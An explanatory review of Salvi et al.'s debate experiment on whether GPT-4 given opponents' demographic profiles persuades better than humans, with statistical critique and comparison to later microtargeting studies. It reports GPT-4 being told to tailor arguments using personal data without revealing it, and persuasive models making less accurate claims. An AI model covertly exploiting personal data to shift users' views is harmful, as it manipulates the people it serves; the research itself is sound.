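# Salvi et al.'s debate experiment on personalized persuasion by GPT-4

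## What did the experiment test, and how was it run?

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, can change people's minds in a live debate better than another person can. They also tested whether giving GPT-4 a few facts about its opponent makes it more persuasive. GPT-4 moved opinions further than human debaters did when it had those facts, but its effect did not differ significantly from theirs when it didn't.

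Francesco Salvi, Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Riccardo Gallotti and Robert West ran the experiment while working at EPFL (the technical university in Lausanne), the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Trento and Princeton University. They randomized who debated whom, on what topic, and whether the opponent knew anything about the participant. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment, so the researchers can attribute to the treatment any difference in how far opinions move.

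### Why they ran it

Personalization means giving a persuader information about the person addressed so that it can tailor its arguments. Campaigns, especially political ones, already send different messages to different people, which is known as microtargeting, but researchers disagree about how much this helps. Campaigners also have to profile the audience and write a version for each group, and they cannot answer objections through a leaflet or an advertisement. Salvi and colleagues expected language models to remove these limits. A model can produce a new version of an argument with little effort and then defend it in conversation, and earlier research had found that AI systems can infer personal traits from data such as Facebook likes and Reddit posts.

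Most earlier tests of AI persuasion had used static messages, which participants read but could not reply to. Giovanna Rauzi slightly overstates this study's novelty in FBK's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) now more persuasive than humans in debates?* (2025) when she calls it the first to analyze persuasion in real conversations. In the study's preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) cite a 2020 chatbot that tried to persuade people to give to charity and a 2021 automated debating system. They found no direct comparison between people and a current language model at the same live task.

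They also wanted to know how much a small amount of personal data would help GPT-4 persuade someone. In EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion*, West described the personal facts used in the experiment as only a proxy for what a model could learn about somebody from social media.

### One session, step by step

Participants first completed a short survey of their gender, age, ethnicity, education level, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, the researchers' web platform randomly assigned each participant who had finished the survey to a condition and paired them with either another participant or GPT-4. The platform also drew a topic for each pair and assigned one side to argue PRO (in support of the proposition) and the other CON (against it).

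Before learning their side, participants had one minute to rate how much they agreed with the proposition, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and how much they had thought about it before. The debate followed, all in typed text:

- an opening of four minutes, in which participants set out their main arguments
- a rebuttal of three minutes, in which they answered their opponent's opening
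- a conclusion of three minutes, in which they answered the rebuttal or repeated their case.

The debates followed a simplified version of the format used in student debating competitions. Participants wrote their opening before they read their opponent's, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that this order made some participants more convinced of the side they had just argued.

After the debate, participants rated the same proposition again. They guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI, and then the researchers told them the answer. To keep people from treating the session as a game of spotting the AI, the researchers had told them that their goal was to be as persuasive as possible. The median participant took 16 minutes, and everyone who completed the task earned about $3.15. Because the two ratings were so close together, the experiment measured immediate changes of opinion and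 cannot show whether they last.

### The conditions and the people in them

The researchers varied whether the opponent was a human or GPT-4, whether the opponent received the participant's six survey answers, and whether the topic had low, medium or high strength of opinion. This gave 12 conditions. Each had 50 debates, five on each of the ten topics at its level of opinion strength, for 600 debates in all. Half of the debates were between two people and half were between one person and GPT-4, so the experiment needed 900 participants.

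The researchers compared every other kind of debate with a Human–Human baseline, in which two people debated without knowing anything about each other. In the personalized human debates, only one debater saw a profile of the other, and the analysis includes only the person whose profile was shown. This matches the personalized GPT-4 debates, where the opponent also had information about the participant. The analysis includes both people from each baseline debate. The main comparisons therefore use 750 participants (300 from the baseline and 150 from each of the other three kinds of debate), although the figure usually reported is 900.

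The researchers recruited adults in the United States between December 2023 and April 2024 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person could debate only once. About 45% were under 35, and fewer than 5% were 65 or older. In Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025), the computer scientist David Losada called the sample biased and said it consisted mostly of Americans who regularly use one experimentation platform. The researchers did not calculate beforehand how many people they needed, and chose a number similar to those in earlier studies.

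The experiment would fail if the human opponents pasted in text from ChatGPT, so the researchers prohibited AI tools and read every debate. They threw out 20 debates for clear signs of AI use or plagiarism and 13 more for empty, nonsensical or incomplete answers, then recruited new people to replace them.

### The topics

The researchers started with 60 propositions from sources such as ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments on public controversies, and the practice topics of the National Speech & Debate Association. They wanted broad questions that anybody could understand and argue from either side without research, so "Should the US Senate keep the filibuster?" was too technical.

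Twenty US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then rated each proposition for how much they agreed with it, how much they knew about it and how easy it would be to debate. The researchers dropped the ten propositions with the most one-sided opinions and the 20 least debatable of the rest. They sorted the remaining 30 by strength, the average distance between each worker's agreement rating and the neutral score of 3 on a 1-to-5 scale, and divided them into low-, medium- and high-strength clusters of ten.

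| Cluster | Examples |
|---|---|
| Low strength | Keeping the penny in circulation; legal abortion; the death penalty |
| Medium strength | Using animals in research; the Electoral College; free public college |
| High strength | School uniforms; race in college admissions; a basic income for every citizen |

The results for the ten "high-strength" topics are weak evidence about people with firm opinions. In the preprint, Salvi and colleagues report that the topic clusters correlated very poorly with how strongly the participants themselves felt when they rated their topics. Twenty raters per topic may have been too few for a reliable ranking. The high-strength cluster includes school uniforms and the value of arts education, while abortion and the death penalty are in the low-strength one. The labels are easy to misread, and Dolan (2025), in *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman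 persuasiveness is already a reality”*, described the high-strength topics as highly polarizing.

### GPT-4's instructions

The experiment used gpt-4-0613, a fixed version of GPT-4. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the model's shutdown date, so anyone repeating the experiment now will normally need a different model.

The researchers asked GPT-4 to pretend to be in an online debate, gave it the topic and its side, and limited it to one or two sentences at each stage. They told it to skip greetings such as "Ladies and gentlemen", since there was no audience, and not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. For the rebuttal and the conclusion, they included what the opponent had just written in the prompt.

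In the personalized condition, the prompt also contained the participant's six survey answers, with political orientation marked "important!". GPT-4 was instructed to "astutely use this information" to write arguments more likely to convince this opponent, and never to mention the characteristics or that it knew them. Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* describes two of these debates, in which GPT-4 argued for a basic income. It stressed economic growth and the freedom to invest in skills and businesses when debating a middle-aged white Republican man, and a safety net and economic justice when debating a middle-aged Black Democratic woman.

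In the prompts that the preprint reproduces, the words "persuade" and "convince" occur only in the passage about personal information. Without a profile, GPT-4 was told to argue a side but not explicitly told to change its opponent's mind. Personalized GPT-4 had both the personal information and that explicit instruction, so any advantage over the version without a profile might not come from the personal information alone. The human debaters all knew that they were supposed to persuade.

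### Scoring a change of mind

A raw rating does not show who persuaded whom, because a move from 4 to 3 is a success for an opponent arguing CON and a failure for one arguing PRO. The researchers therefore converted each rating, A, into a score for agreement with the opponent's side:

- if the participant argued PRO, the aligned score is 6 − A
- if the participant argued CON, the aligned score is A.

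A participant who has to argue for school uniforms might rate the proposition 4 before the debate and 3 after it. Her aligned score would rise from 2 to 3, one point toward her opponent's position. The conversion assumes the scale is symmetrical around 3, so that agreeing with a proposition at 4 is the same as agreeing with its opposite at 2.

However, participants were assigned sides at random, regardless of their beliefs. Suppose another participant dislikes uniforms, rates the proposition 2 and also has to argue PRO. His aligned score starts at 4 because he already agrees with his opponent. If he finishes at 3 on the original scale, his aligned score drops to 3, which counts as a move away from the opponent, although he may have found his own arguments better than he expected. A participant who starts at 1 and argues PRO has an aligned score of 5 and cannot move any closer to the opponent.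 So the measure captures how far people end up on their opponent's side after arguing against it, which is a bit different from winning over somebody who disagrees.

Salvi and colleagues assigned sides at random because they needed randomization to identify causal effects, and because matching people with opposite opinions in real time would have been hard. As a result, some human opponents defended positions they did not hold.

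### The plan and the two published versions

The researchers preregistered the study on 18 December 2023, publicly recording its planned design and analysis. Preregistration is meant to stop researchers from trying several analyses and presenting the most striking as what they had planned. The design was 3 × 3, with three kinds of debate (Human–Human, GPT-4 without a profile, GPT-4 with a profile) on three clusters of topics. The researchers said they might also give profiles to humans on a sample of topics if resources allowed.

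Salvi and colleagues later ran the personalized Human–Human condition on all 30 topics and redescribed the experiment as 2 × 2 × 3. They disclose the change in the published paper and report that the original 3 × 3 analysis gave consistent results. The deviation seems mild, since the comparison between personalized GPT-4 and the Human–Human baseline was planned from the start. The finding that humans gained nothing from the same information, however, comes from the expanded condition.

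The expansion also explains why two sets of figures are in circulation. Salvi and colleagues posted the preprint on 21 March 2024, when they had finished only 110 of the 150 debates in which a human received a profile. It covers 820 people, with the odds of greater agreement with the opponent 81.7% higher for personalized GPT-4 than for the baseline. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version online on 19 May 2025, with 900 people and a figure of 81.2%. Both figures are increases in odds, and the chance of being persuaded rises by less. The 80 additional participants all came from the remaining 40 debates, which were not part of the GPT-4 or baseline conditions. Because both figures come from essentially the same debates, the second does not independently confirm the first.

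## What did it find, and how strong is the evidence?

Salvi and colleagues estimated the following differences from the Human–Human baseline:

| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement with the opponent, relative to the baseline | 95% confidence interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a profile | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without a profile | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
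| Human with a profile | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

A confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05. Only the result for personalized GPT-4 is statistically significant, and the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

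Salvi and colleagues describe GPT-4 without a profile as "on par" with human opponents. That claim is a bit too strong, because the confidence interval runs from somewhat worse than people to a good deal better. Other research does point to rough parity. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies and found almost no average difference between language models and people (0.02 standard deviations, P = 0.53), although results varied a lot between studies. Two of the 12 comparisons come from Salvi et al.'s experiment, and the one with personalized GPT-4 is the only one of the 12 in which the model had personal information.

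### What 81% higher odds means

The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another, so odds that are 81.2% higher correspond to an odds ratio of 1.812.

If 30% of baseline participants finish above some point on the agreement scale, their odds of doing so are 30/70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of about 0.78, or a chance of about 44%. If the chance itself had risen by 81%, it would be 54%. With a starting chance of 10%, the same odds ratio gives about 17%.

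The researchers worked with odds because the outcome was a rating from 1 to 5, and the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as the step from 3 to 4. Their model (a partial proportional odds model) uses the aligned score, on which higher numbers mean more agreement with the opponent. It estimates the odds of finishing above each of four cut-points, a = 1, 2, 3 and 4:

log odds of finishing above a = (a term for the cut-point) + (a term for the starting score) + β

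β is zero for the baseline, and e^β is the odds ratio for any other kind of debate. The model lets the starting score matter more at some cut-points than at others, but it assumes that the kind of opponent multiplies the odds by the same factor at all four. Salvi and colleagues tested that assumption in the preprint and found no significant violation for any kind of opponent.

Salvi et al. also express the main result as a percentage, saying that personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. This figure matches the odds ratio divided by one plus the odds ratio (1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644). It applies to two people with the same starting score, one of whom debates personalized GPT-4 and the other a person. If they finish on opposite sides of a given cut-point, there is a 64.4% chance that the one above it debated GPT-4.

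That is exact for a single cut-point, but most readers will take the figure to be about who ended up agreeing more over the whole scale. If opinion is continuous, so that exact ties disappear, the model implies a different formula, where OR is the odds ratio:

OR × (OR − 1 − ln OR) / (OR − 1)²

This gives about 60%, with a range of 54% to 65% across the confidence interval. Neither percentage is the share of debates won, because nobody judged the debates and no participant faced both kinds of opponent.

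### How far opinions moved

Salvi and colleagues also ran a linear regression, which suits ratings less well but gives the effect in points. Participants who debated personalized GPT-4 moved 0.36 points further toward their opponent's position on the five-point scale than those in the baseline condition (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.60).

More than half of the gap between personalized GPT-4 and the human baseline comes from people moving away from their human opponents' side. In the preprint, Salvi and colleagues report that baseline participants moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's side, while participants facing personalized GPT-4 moved 0.14 points toward it. On average, participants also moved away from opponents when facing GPT-4 without a profile or a human with one.

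Even the average movement of 0.14 toward GPT-4's position is uncertain. Individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.18, so with 150 participants the margin of error is about 0.19, and the true average could be zero. The evidence that personalized GPT-4 did better than human debaters is much stronger than the evidence that it moved people toward its position.

Salvi and colleagues attribute participants' shifts away from their opponents' positions partly to self-persuasion, since participants wrote their own case first. They also cite earlier research in which opinions hardened when people expressed them or met opposing views, and an older study in which the order of arguments strongly influenced opinion change.

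The experiment can't test this explanation because no group wrote arguments without an opponent. If such a group had moved 0.4 points toward its assigned side, human debaters would have been pulling people back from that position, and personalized GPT-4 would have pulled harder. If the group had not moved at all, human debaters would have been pushing people away from the opponent's side. The comparison between opponents holds in both cases because everyone argued an assigned side. But the experiment doesn't show the effect of the debate itself or of answering the same question twice.

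### Did the personal information help?

Testing whether the profile mattered requires comparing GPT-4 with a profile to GPT-4 without one, not to human debaters. Each of these GPT-4 groups had 150 participants. Their odds ratios relative to human debaters were 1.812 with the profile and 1.219 without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.49, and Salvi and colleagues report P = 0.04 for this difference.

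This is much weaker evidence than the main result. A P value of 0.04 implies a confidence interval from barely above 1 (no difference) to a little above 2. A standard correction for making two comparisons would push P above 0.05. Some of the difference could also come from the personalized prompt's explicit instruction to persuade.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 exploited personal information "far more effectively than humans". The estimates point that way. With a profile, the odds of greater agreement were 1.49 times as high as without one for GPT-4, and 0.84 times as high for people. But two effects may not differ significantly from each other even when one is significant and the other is not. Supporting the claim requires a direct test of whether the profile helped GPT-4 more than it helped people, and the researchers report none in the main text.

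A rough calculation from the published figures, treating the groups as independent, gives a ratio of about 1.8 between the two effects, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 3. The claim may well be right, but the evidence is borderline, because a ratio of 1 would mean the effects are equal. The researchers have published the debate dataset, which would allow a proper test.

### Strong opinions and different groups

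When the researchers analyzed the three topic clusters separately, personalized GPT-4 had a significant advantage on low- and medium-strength topics but not on high-strength ones (+64.2%, 95% confidence interval −14.7% to +216.1%, P = 0.14). However, that last estimate is not much lower than the overall figure, and its interval is wide because each analysis uses only a third of the participants.

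Salvi and colleagues also ran their preregistered analysis, which leaves out the human debaters with profiles. In that analysis, personalized GPT-4 had a significant effect in all three clusters. Leaving out a group that never debated GPT-4 was enough to make the high-strength result significant, so that result is borderline rather than a clear failure.

In the preprint, Salvi and colleagues examined which participants changed their rating in either direction. The topic's cluster made little difference. People who started with moderate opinions were more likely to change than people who started neutral, and people at the ends of the scale were about as likely to change as the neutral ones. Participants changed their ratings less often on topics that raters in the preliminary survey had known more about.

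Salvi and colleagues write that GPT-4 outperformed people "across every topic and demographic", which is hard to establish with five debates per topic for each kind of opponent. The demographic analysis in the preprint doesn't establish it either, because Salvi and colleagues tested whether some groups were easier to persuade in general, not whether GPT-4's advantage differed between groups. Republicans were more open than Democrats to their opponent's side (odds 60% higher, P = 0.02), but this was the only significant result among 25 demographic estimates, about what chance would produce. Adjusting for demographics barely changed the advantage of personalized GPT-4.

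### Were the human debaters at a disadvantage?

Human opponents may have argued less well for positions they did not hold, which would make GPT-4 look better than it was.

Salvi and colleagues tested in two ways whether GPT-4's advantage arose because some human opponents had to argue for positions they didn't hold. First, they added the opponents' prior opinions to the model and found no significant effect (P = 0.22). In a similar check on debates between people, reported in the preprint, the estimate pointed in the opposite direction from the one this explanation predicts. Second, they kept only opponents whose assigned side matched their prior opinion. Personalized GPT-4 still had an advantage, with odds 122.8% higher than the baseline (P = 0.03). This makes it less likely that insincerity explains the whole result, but the interval (+6.2% to +367.3%) is too wide to show whether sincere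 opponents narrow the gap.

The time limit is harder to dismiss. People given a profile of their opponent had four minutes to read it, think of an angle and type an opening, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have held them back. Salvi told Dolan that most people don't know how to tailor arguments on the fly. He may be right, but the experiment can't separate a lack of skill from a lack of time. With more preparation or some campaigning experience, people might have made better use of the same facts.

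The human debaters were also ordinary paid participants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against much stronger opponents, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Across four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations, the AI systems were reliably more persuasive. This makes it harder to attribute the AI advantage in general to weak human opponents, although it doesn't show how GPT-4 would have done against experts in 2024.

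### Did people give way because they were facing an AI?

Participants correctly guessed that their opponent was an AI in about three out of four debates with GPT-4. In debates between people, 52.0% guessed correctly, no better than chance. Participants who believed they had faced an AI moved further toward their opponent's position (odds 37.4% higher, P = 0.03).

Salvi and colleagues stress that the link between believing the opponent was an AI and agreeing with it is only a correlation. People may concede a point more easily when they haven't lost to a human, or they may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good. After the researchers adjusted for what participants believed, personalized GPT-4 still raised the odds of agreement by 70.2% (95% confidence interval +17.8% to +146.0%). They conclude that beliefs about the opponent can't explain the effect, and think better arguments are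 a more likely cause.

Adjusting for whether participants thought their opponent was a human or an AI is not decisive. They guessed after the debate, so the debate could have influenced their guess, and adjusting for something the treatment affects can introduce a new bias. A better test would keep the arguments the same and change only what people believe about their source.

In *From People to Prompts* (2026), the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino had participants discuss matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. Participants who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. They tended to see an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

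This fits the self-persuasion account of the debate experiment. If people argue less forcefully against an apparent AI, they give themselves fewer reasons to stick to their side. However, Tomaino found that the AI's advantage shrank when participants had an explicit goal of persuading their partner. Salvi's participants all had that goal, and they had to write three rounds of arguments whether they faced a person or GPT-4. Tomaino's effect could therefore explain part of GPT-4's advantage, but probably less than it would in an ordinary chat.

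People don't always yield more readily to an opponent they recognize as an AI. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes research in which the conversations reduced belief whether or not people recognized the AI. A general readiness to yield to machines also doesn't explain why GPT-4 did better with a participant's profile than without one, since participants faced an AI in both cases.

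### Why might a profile have helped?

The researchers compared GPT-4's writing with people's using LIWC-22, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns and emotions and scores features such as analytical style. GPT-4's arguments were more analytical and harder to read. People wrote more, used "I" and "you" more often, told more stories, and appealed more to similarity and trust. The instructions given to GPT-4 about length and about addressing its opponent account for some of these differences.

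However, Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in style between GPT-4 with a profile and GPT-4 without one. They suspect that the profile changed which issues GPT-4 raised. As an example, Salvi told Dolan that in debates on a basic income, GPT-4 changed its arguments depending on its opponent's political party. Those arguments could have the same length, tone and reading level, so measures of style would not detect the change.

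The explanation is plausible, but the researchers offer it as a hypothesis, and a few selected debates can't show that the different arguments caused the different results. An experiment could test this by giving some participants arguments that GPT-4 had written for someone with a very different profile. If those worked just as well, the advantage would have to come from something other than the match between argument and person, such as the extra instruction to persuade.

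## Does personal information make AI more persuasive?

Personal information probably makes AI more persuasive, but by much less than the debate experiment suggests. Experiments with far larger samples have found either no gain in political persuasion or a gain of less than one point on a 0-to-100 opinion scale. Some smaller studies report clearer benefits, but several measured how persuasive a message seemed rather than whether it changed anyone's mind.

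### What targeting needs in order to work

Microtargeting can only work if different people respond differently to the same argument, and if the persuader can predict how.

Suppose a campaign has two arguments for a policy, one about cost and one about fairness. If the cost argument moves everyone by 6 points and the fairness argument moves everyone by 5, the campaign should send everyone the cost argument, and personal data can't improve the result. Now suppose that half the audience moves 8 points on hearing about cost and 4 on hearing about fairness, while the other half does the reverse. Sending everyone the same argument gains 6 points on average, and matching each person to the more effective argument gains 8. If the campaign matches a share q of the audience correctly, it gains 4 + 4q points, which is 7 if it is right three times in four and 6 if it is right half the time. If it is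 wrong more often than right, it would do better to send everyone the same argument.

Long before campaigns could use language models, political scientists were arguing about whether people differ enough for personalized persuasion to work. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. The ads moved opinions of a candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts. Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic ads than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans showed no matching pattern. The experiments did not measure personality or moral values, so people's responses may still vary with those traits.

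Ben Tappin and colleagues found a larger benefit from targeting in 2023, according to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They first showed video ads about an immigration bill or a basic income to more than 23,000 people, and trained a statistical model on who responded to which ad. They then used the model to choose ads for over 5,000 new participants. Choosing ads by a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best ad. Adding more characteristics didn't help, and the benefit varied a lot between the two policies.

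Tappin and colleagues could learn from thousands of earlier responses, but a language model given only a profile has to guess which argument will suit the person, and may be wrong.

### The right profile, the wrong profile and no profile

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested those guesses on 8,587 people in the United States. Participants first reported ten facts about themselves: the kind of information Salvi and colleagues collected, plus religion, location, ideology and political engagement. Most of them then read one message of about 200 words, which GPT-4 had written to persuade them on one of four issues. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions:

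- a message tailored to one, three, five, seven or nine of their real characteristics
- a message tailored to characteristics they did not have
- an untailored message, which GPT-4 wrote without any profile
- no message.

This table gives the change in support compared with the group that read nothing, in percentage points:

| Issue | Correct profile | No profile | False profile |
|---|---|---|---|
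| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| All four (weighted by precision) | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

Overall, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the untailored ones, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.226). The P value implies a confidence interval from about −3.6 to +0.9 pp, so the result is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one. Giving GPT-4 more facts didn't clearly help either. Each additional characteristic added 0.13 pp (P = 0.20), and messages based on nine characteristics were not significantly better than those based on one.

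The false profiles test whether the match between argument and person matters, which Salvi et al.'s experiment did not test. On NATO, it clearly did matter, because messages based on a correct profile were almost 5 percentage points more persuasive than those based on a false one. But GPT-4's untargeted message was more persuasive than either. Tailoring may have led GPT-4 to pass over the best general argument in favor of one aimed at, say, a young Democrat.

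Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The most persuasive argument for a policy may depend little on who receives it. GPT-4 may also misjudge what particular groups believe, or it may have learned one typical view for each group in training, which would make its tailored messages seem stereotyped. They caution that they tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and that tailoring might help more in conversation.

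### Were demographics the wrong data?

The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz replied in a letter to the journal that these results could not settle whether AI can make personalized persuasion work. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answer two objections from the letter. One is that GPT-4 had not tailored the messages enough, which they agree is possible. Participants who read a correctly tailored message were only about 4 percentage points more likely to say that it would persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves.

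Teeny and Matz also argued that researchers should expect a null result from simple demographics, and that richer psychological data would work better. Hackenburg and Margetts call this puzzling, because decades of research link party, race, age and gender to political attitudes, and because these are the data campaigns have. They add that they never concluded that personalization doesn't work, only that current models are not guaranteed to benefit from it.

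In Salvi et al.'s debates, a profile of only six simple demographic facts helped GPT-4 persuade people. That result is harder to explain if such facts are too crude to help, as the objection about demographics claims, though the objection may be right about targeting in general.

Most of the evidence that psychological data makes AI more persuasive comes from studies that measured different outcomes from Salvi et al.'s. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT match messages to people's personality, political ideology or moral concerns. Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, the matched messages were more influential than unmatched ones, both for consumer products and for climate change appeals. The researchers measured how persuasive or effective people found the messages, and in some cases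 how much they were willing to pay or donate, but not whether they changed their position on a political issue.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied openness to experience, the personality trait of seeking out new ideas and experiences. British participants rated the persuasiveness of ten political ads from 1 to 5. They rated real Facebook ads higher when the ads matched their own openness. The researchers then had language models rewrite ads for people high or low in openness. The link between matching and ratings was of borderline significance for GPT-3's versions (P = 0.057). It was significant for ChatGPT's, but less than half as strong as for the real ads.

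Simchon and colleagues calculate that good matching would lead 2,490 more people in every 100,000 to be "persuaded", meaning that their rating of the ad would pass the midpoint of the scale. They defend such ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which self-reported persuasion correlated with attitudes or intentions at 0.41. That correlation is only moderate, and people can find an ad convincing because they already agree with it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on AI persuasion that adapts to physiological signals, treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes. It cites charity conversations in which a chatbot's style changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their decisions to donate.

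The experiments with rewritten ads also had no neutral ad for comparison. Everyone saw a version for people high in openness or a version for people low in it, so the results show only that a good match beats a bad match. As the NATO messages illustrate, a message can beat a badly matched one and still do worse than a message for everybody. The same caution applies to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), which found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of personality-tailored ads.

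*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested how correct and false personalization affected donations. Falsely personalized appeals consistently raised less than the others, while correctly personalized appeals raised more than generic ones only in the second of two studies. False personalization therefore seems to reduce donations more reliably than correct personalization increases them.

### What happens in conversation?

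A model can use personal information in every reply of a conversation, but a static message gives it only one attempt. Argyle et al. (2025) compared four strategies in two preregistered experiments, using GPT-4 to argue against participants' views on immigration and school education. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), neither personalized messages nor interactive chats changed attitudes more than a single generic message. Motivational interviewing, in which the chatbot encourages people to reason themselves toward a new view, was often the least effective.

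The best evidence comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). Their three experiments included 76,977 adults in the UK, most of whom talked with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

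The researchers randomized whether the system had personal information, and they supplied it in three ways, which their 2025 preprint sets out:

- They added the participant's initial rating, and the participant's own written reasons for it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models further on successful conversations, about half of which came with personal data. The data included people's initial views and reasons as well as items such as age, gender, education, ideology and party.
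- They trained a second model, known as a reward model, to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and gave it the same personal data.

This is much richer information than Salvi et al.'s GPT-4 had, since a person's own reasons show what a persuader needs to answer. Even so, personalization added only 0.43 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Conversations without it moved opinions by 8.5 points, so personal information made the models about 5% more persuasive. The gain did not exceed 1 point for any method in any experiment.

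Other changes mostly made more difference:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (pp) |
|---|---|
| Personal information, all methods together | 0.43 |
| Reward model, applied to leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model, applied to open models | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

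The last row compares two versions of the same model that probably differ only in post-training, the training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from large amounts of text. On leading commercial models, the reward model increased persuasiveness barely more than personal information did, so the effect of post-training is not always much larger.

The researchers also tried moral reframing, in which the model appeals to the other person's values. This is similar to personalization, and it did significantly worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

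Hackenburg and colleagues think that the models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 percentage points of persuasion. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because instructions that produce more claims may also change the conversation in other ways. But if they did, that would explain why a profile adds so little, since a model that can raise 25 points in one conversation gains less from knowing in advance which of them will appeal to the listener.

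Responses with more information were often less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, since telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

### Does it help if the model knows someone for longer?

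A chatbot that remembers months of conversations could hold far more information about a person than any survey collects. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this kind of memory over five days. Each day, 992 people talked with a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes. For one group, the model received summaries of the earlier conversations. For another, it received a profile based on a long survey of personality, life events and habits. For a third, it received no personal information.

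Participants rated both personalized models as much more tailored to them. But after the first session, they were less inclined to follow those models' advice than people whose model had no personal information about them (by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the survey profile). The gap had narrowed considerably by the fifth day. In a separate task at the end, personalization did not make people accept more of the AI's impossible suggestions. The memory group did accept somewhat more of its plausible ones (P = 0.027), but the researchers had not planned that analysis and did not correct it for multiple comparisons.

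Personal information can't have put people off on the first day, because the memory group's model had no memories yet. Akbulut and colleagues point out that this model already had instructions on how to personalize its replies, which may explain the first-day difference. So an instruction to personalize may change how a model behaves even when it has no personal information to use.

The study tested advice, and the model had no position to argue for, so its results provide little evidence about political persuasion. They do suggest that people don't automatically trust a model more because it knows more about them.

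### Why did the profile seem to matter more in the debates?

The 0.36-point advantage in Salvi et al.'s experiment is over human debaters and on a five-point scale, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.43 pp advantage in Hackenburg et al.'s. The 81.2% increase in odds is also relative to humans, although *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) misreports it as the gain over a persuader without personal data.

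In Salvi et al.'s experiment, the odds ratio between GPT-4 with a profile and GPT-4 without one was about 1.49 (P = 0.04). If log odds convert into points at the same rate as in the comparison with humans, the profile added about 0.24 points on the five-point scale. That is about 6 pp, or 14 times the 0.43 pp gain in Hackenburg et al.'s experiments. The conversion is rough, and the interval around the estimate runs from about 0.3 to 12 pp.

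Conversation alone can't explain a gap that large, because Hackenburg and colleagues also used conversations. The model isn't a good explanation either, because Hackenburg and Margetts used GPT-4 at about the same stage of its development, and newer models gained little from personal data in the later experiments. The kind of data also doesn't explain the gap, since Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from similar facts and Hackenburg and colleagues found only a small one from much richer information.

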